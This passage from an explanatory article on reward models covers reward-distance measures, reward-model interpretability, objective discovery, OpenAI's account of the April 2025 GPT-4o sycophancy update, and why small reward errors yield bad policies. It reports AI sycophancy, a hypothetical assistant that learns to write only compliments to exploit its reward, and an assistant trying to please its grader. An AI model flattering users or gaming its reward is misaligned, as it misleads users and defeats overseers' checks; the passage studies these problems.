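where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The result is the same for any two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. If the episode ends after one response, γ is 0 and the step just subtracts the average score for the prompt. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance:

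distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Suppose one prompt has three equally likely responses with rewards (0, 1, 2).

| Second reward | ρ | Distance from (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 100) | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the averages turns (0, 1, 2) into (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 4) into (−2, 0, 2). The results are perfectly correlated, so the distance is 0. Reversing the order of one set gives the largest possible distance. Because two different functions can have a distance of 0, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls EPIC a pseudometric rather than a true metric.

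A distance of 0 means that the two rewards have the same best policy when only reward counts. In language-model training with a KL penalty, the penalty counts too, so the scale of the rewards matters. In the earlier three-response example, rewards of (0, 1, 2) gave response C a probability of 0.53. With the same penalty, rewards of (0, 2, 4) would raise it to 0.80. EPIC treats the two rewards as identical because it ignores scale, but a user would notice the difference.

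The EPIC distance between two rewards guarantees a limit on how much worse the best policy for one can do under the other. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unfamiliar environments. But EPIC's first step averages over randomly combined states, including transitions that can't happen, such as a robot jumping from one end of a corridor to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can give inaccurate values for these transitions, because its training data included no such cases. It proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for how the environment works. Yu and colleagues describe another family of distances, STARC, which give a lower limit on the difference in performance as well as an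 upper one.

Another option is to compare rankings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 runs by the true reward and by the learned reward, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A ranking treats the scores (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 100) as the same, so it doesn't show when one response scores far above the rest.

All of these measures compare one reward with another. In a simulated task, researchers can use the true reward for comparison. Nobody has a formula for how helpful a reply is, so for a chatbot the measures can show that two reward models differ, but not which is correct.

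### Looking inside a reward model

With a reward model's weights, researchers can try to find out which parts of the network produce a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts methods for studying language models to this purpose. Most reward models are language models whose last layer, which would normally score every token, has been replaced with one that produces a single number:

score = w · h + b.

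Here h is the list of activations at the last token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of what each part of the network has added, the score splits exactly into one contribution per part. The library can also apply w to the activations at earlier layers, which shows when a preference between two responses appears. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in score reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, another reward model of the same size, it reached half between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of question.

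Nadaf checked the contributions by replacing the activations of one part of the network as it processed a good response with those from a bad response, then measuring how much the score changed. If the contributions identified causes, the parts with the largest contributions should have produced the largest changes. Across about 695 pairs of responses, the average rank correlation between contribution and score change was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

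Removing a part of a reward model can change a score by much less than that part contributed. Suppose one part contributes 3 points to a score of 5, but a later part contributes more whenever the first is missing. Removing the first might then lower the score by only half a point. Nadaf suggests that such backup routes are the likely explanation for his result. The result shows that a chart of contributions isn't a reliable account of why a response scored well. It also shows that researchers with direct access to a reward model still need the kind of interventions they use on chatbots.

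ArmoRM is harder to inspect because it scores 19 objectives separately and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The library averages the 19 directions by default, so an inspector who looked only at the average could miss an objective that dominates the score for medical questions but barely affects it for recipes.

### Turning scores into readable objectives

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco, which describes a whole reward as a short list of weighted objectives. It uses a series of checkpoints from the model's training:

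1. Have each checkpoint answer the same prompts.
2. Show the sequences of answers to a language model, which proposes what is changing, such as "increase response length".
3. Have a judge model score the answers on each proposed objective.
4. Keep the objective that most improves a weighted sum's prediction of the actual reward.
5. Discard it if different judges score it too differently or if it follows no regular trend during training.
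6. Repeat, concentrating on the prompts where the prediction is worst.

Obj-Disco needs the real reward scores as well as the checkpoints, because its fourth step compares each objective with those scores. Someone who has only the checkpoints could carry out the first three steps and learn which behaviours changed, but couldn't tell a rewarded behaviour from one that merely came along with it, like the dinner assistant's useless remark about tiredness. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues applied the method to training on demonstrations, which has no separate reward. They used the negative of the training loss instead, which they could do because they knew how the training worked.

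An outsider who has the weights from before and after RL could try substituting the implicit reward for the missing scores. The resulting objectives would describe how the policy changed, but would describe the training reward only if training had come close to the best policy for that reward.

To test the lists, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the discovered objectives and divided their score on the original reward by the score of a model trained on that reward directly. The ratio consistently exceeded 90%, which is encouraging, but it doesn't subtract what the model scored before training. If the untrained model scored 0.8 and the one trained on the original reward scored 1.0, a model trained on a useless list could still reach 80%. The results were less encouraging when people compared responses. Shown a response from the original trained model, they picked the Obj-Disco model's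 response as the most similar of four in 35.6% of cases, against 27.1% for the best competing method and 20.6% for the untrained model.

The most useful test used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, Obj-Disco listed an objective that an automated judge considered misaligned, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A simpler method that proposed all the objectives at once never did. Obj-Disco's lists varied a lot between trials. One included the objective about permissiveness and another included "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", so a developer who ran the method only once could be wrong about whether the reward model encourages or discourages such content.

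Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a fault by replacing an objective about describing illegal activities in more detail with one that discouraged such help, then retraining the model on the edited list. Ten further trials found no misaligned objective. At the earlier detection rate, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 7,000, so the edited objectives evidently produced a different model. The experiment doesn't prove that the original objective caused the behaviour, because training against a behaviour can suppress it whatever its cause.

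### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more likely to flatter users and endorse whatever they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened, and is a rare public account of a developer tracing a model's behaviour to the reward.

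OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also made the model more sycophantic.

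Invented numbers show how this can happen without a fault in either signal's code. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, then

frank = 0.7 − 0.3w and flattering = 0.5 + 0.3w.

The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. At a weight of 0.2 it scores 0.64 against the other answer's 0.56, and at 0.5 it scores 0.55 against 0.65. A developer who tested only the main signal on controlled pairs would get the same reassuring result before and after the update, so she would have to test the total to detect the change.

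OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same kind of user approval that the new signal rewarded.

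The account is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, even though the company could see the reward, the data and the earlier versions of the model. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and OpenAI thought that several changes might have contributed together. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train the same starting model twice, with and without them, and compare how often each version flattered users.

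### Why a small error can produce a bad policy

A reward model can be accurate on almost every response a tester checks and still lead RL to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) calls this an error-regret mismatch. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

Suppose the dinner assistant's ordinary suggestions are worth 1 point each, and its reward model scores them correctly. Once in 1,000 replies, the assistant writes nothing but compliments. Such a reply is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error over the assistant's replies is only 0.01, and a sample of 100 replies has a 90% chance of containing no compliments at all. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the compliments a probability of

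0.001 · e¹⁰ / (0.001 · e¹⁰ + 0.999 · e¹) ≈ 0.89.

After training, 89% of the assistant's replies would contain nothing but compliments, and the average true value of all its replies would fall from almost 1 to 0.11. Doubling the penalty would cut that share to about 8%, but the assistant would also learn less from the correct scores.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic sets of test data on which a reward model can stay within that level and still allow a bad policy. The main reason is that training changes which responses the model writes, so the test data no longer represent them. The researchers show that similar problems remain even with the penalties developers commonly use to keep a model near its starting point. Developers can reduce the danger by checking the reward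 model again on responses from the partly trained policy, in which the compliments would no longer be rare.

Even an accurate reward model can make RL extremely slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses a model tends to write, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves. Rewards of (0, 0.01, 0.02) rank three responses perfectly and have an EPIC distance of 0 from (0, 1, 2), but the differences between them provide very little training signal. A less accurate reward model with larger differences between scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same time. The size of these differences also depends on which responses the model in training writes, so the same reward model may work well for training one language model and badly for another.

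### What a known reward leaves open

A developer could know exactly what the reward was and still not know what the assistant had learned, as with the agent that ran past the coin. Her tests might show that the reward gave extra points for short ingredient lists, but the dinner assistant may now prefer few ingredients, prefer pasta, or try to work out what its grader likes.

Knowing the reward tells her which tests to run. Without it, she might not have thought to count ingredients. She could ask for dinner in a kitchen where the only pasta dish has fifteen ingredients and an omelette has three. An assistant that prefers pasta should suggest the pasta, while one that prefers short ingredient lists should suggest the omelette. To separate a preference for short lists from an attempt to please the grader, she could give two copies opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues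 did with o3.
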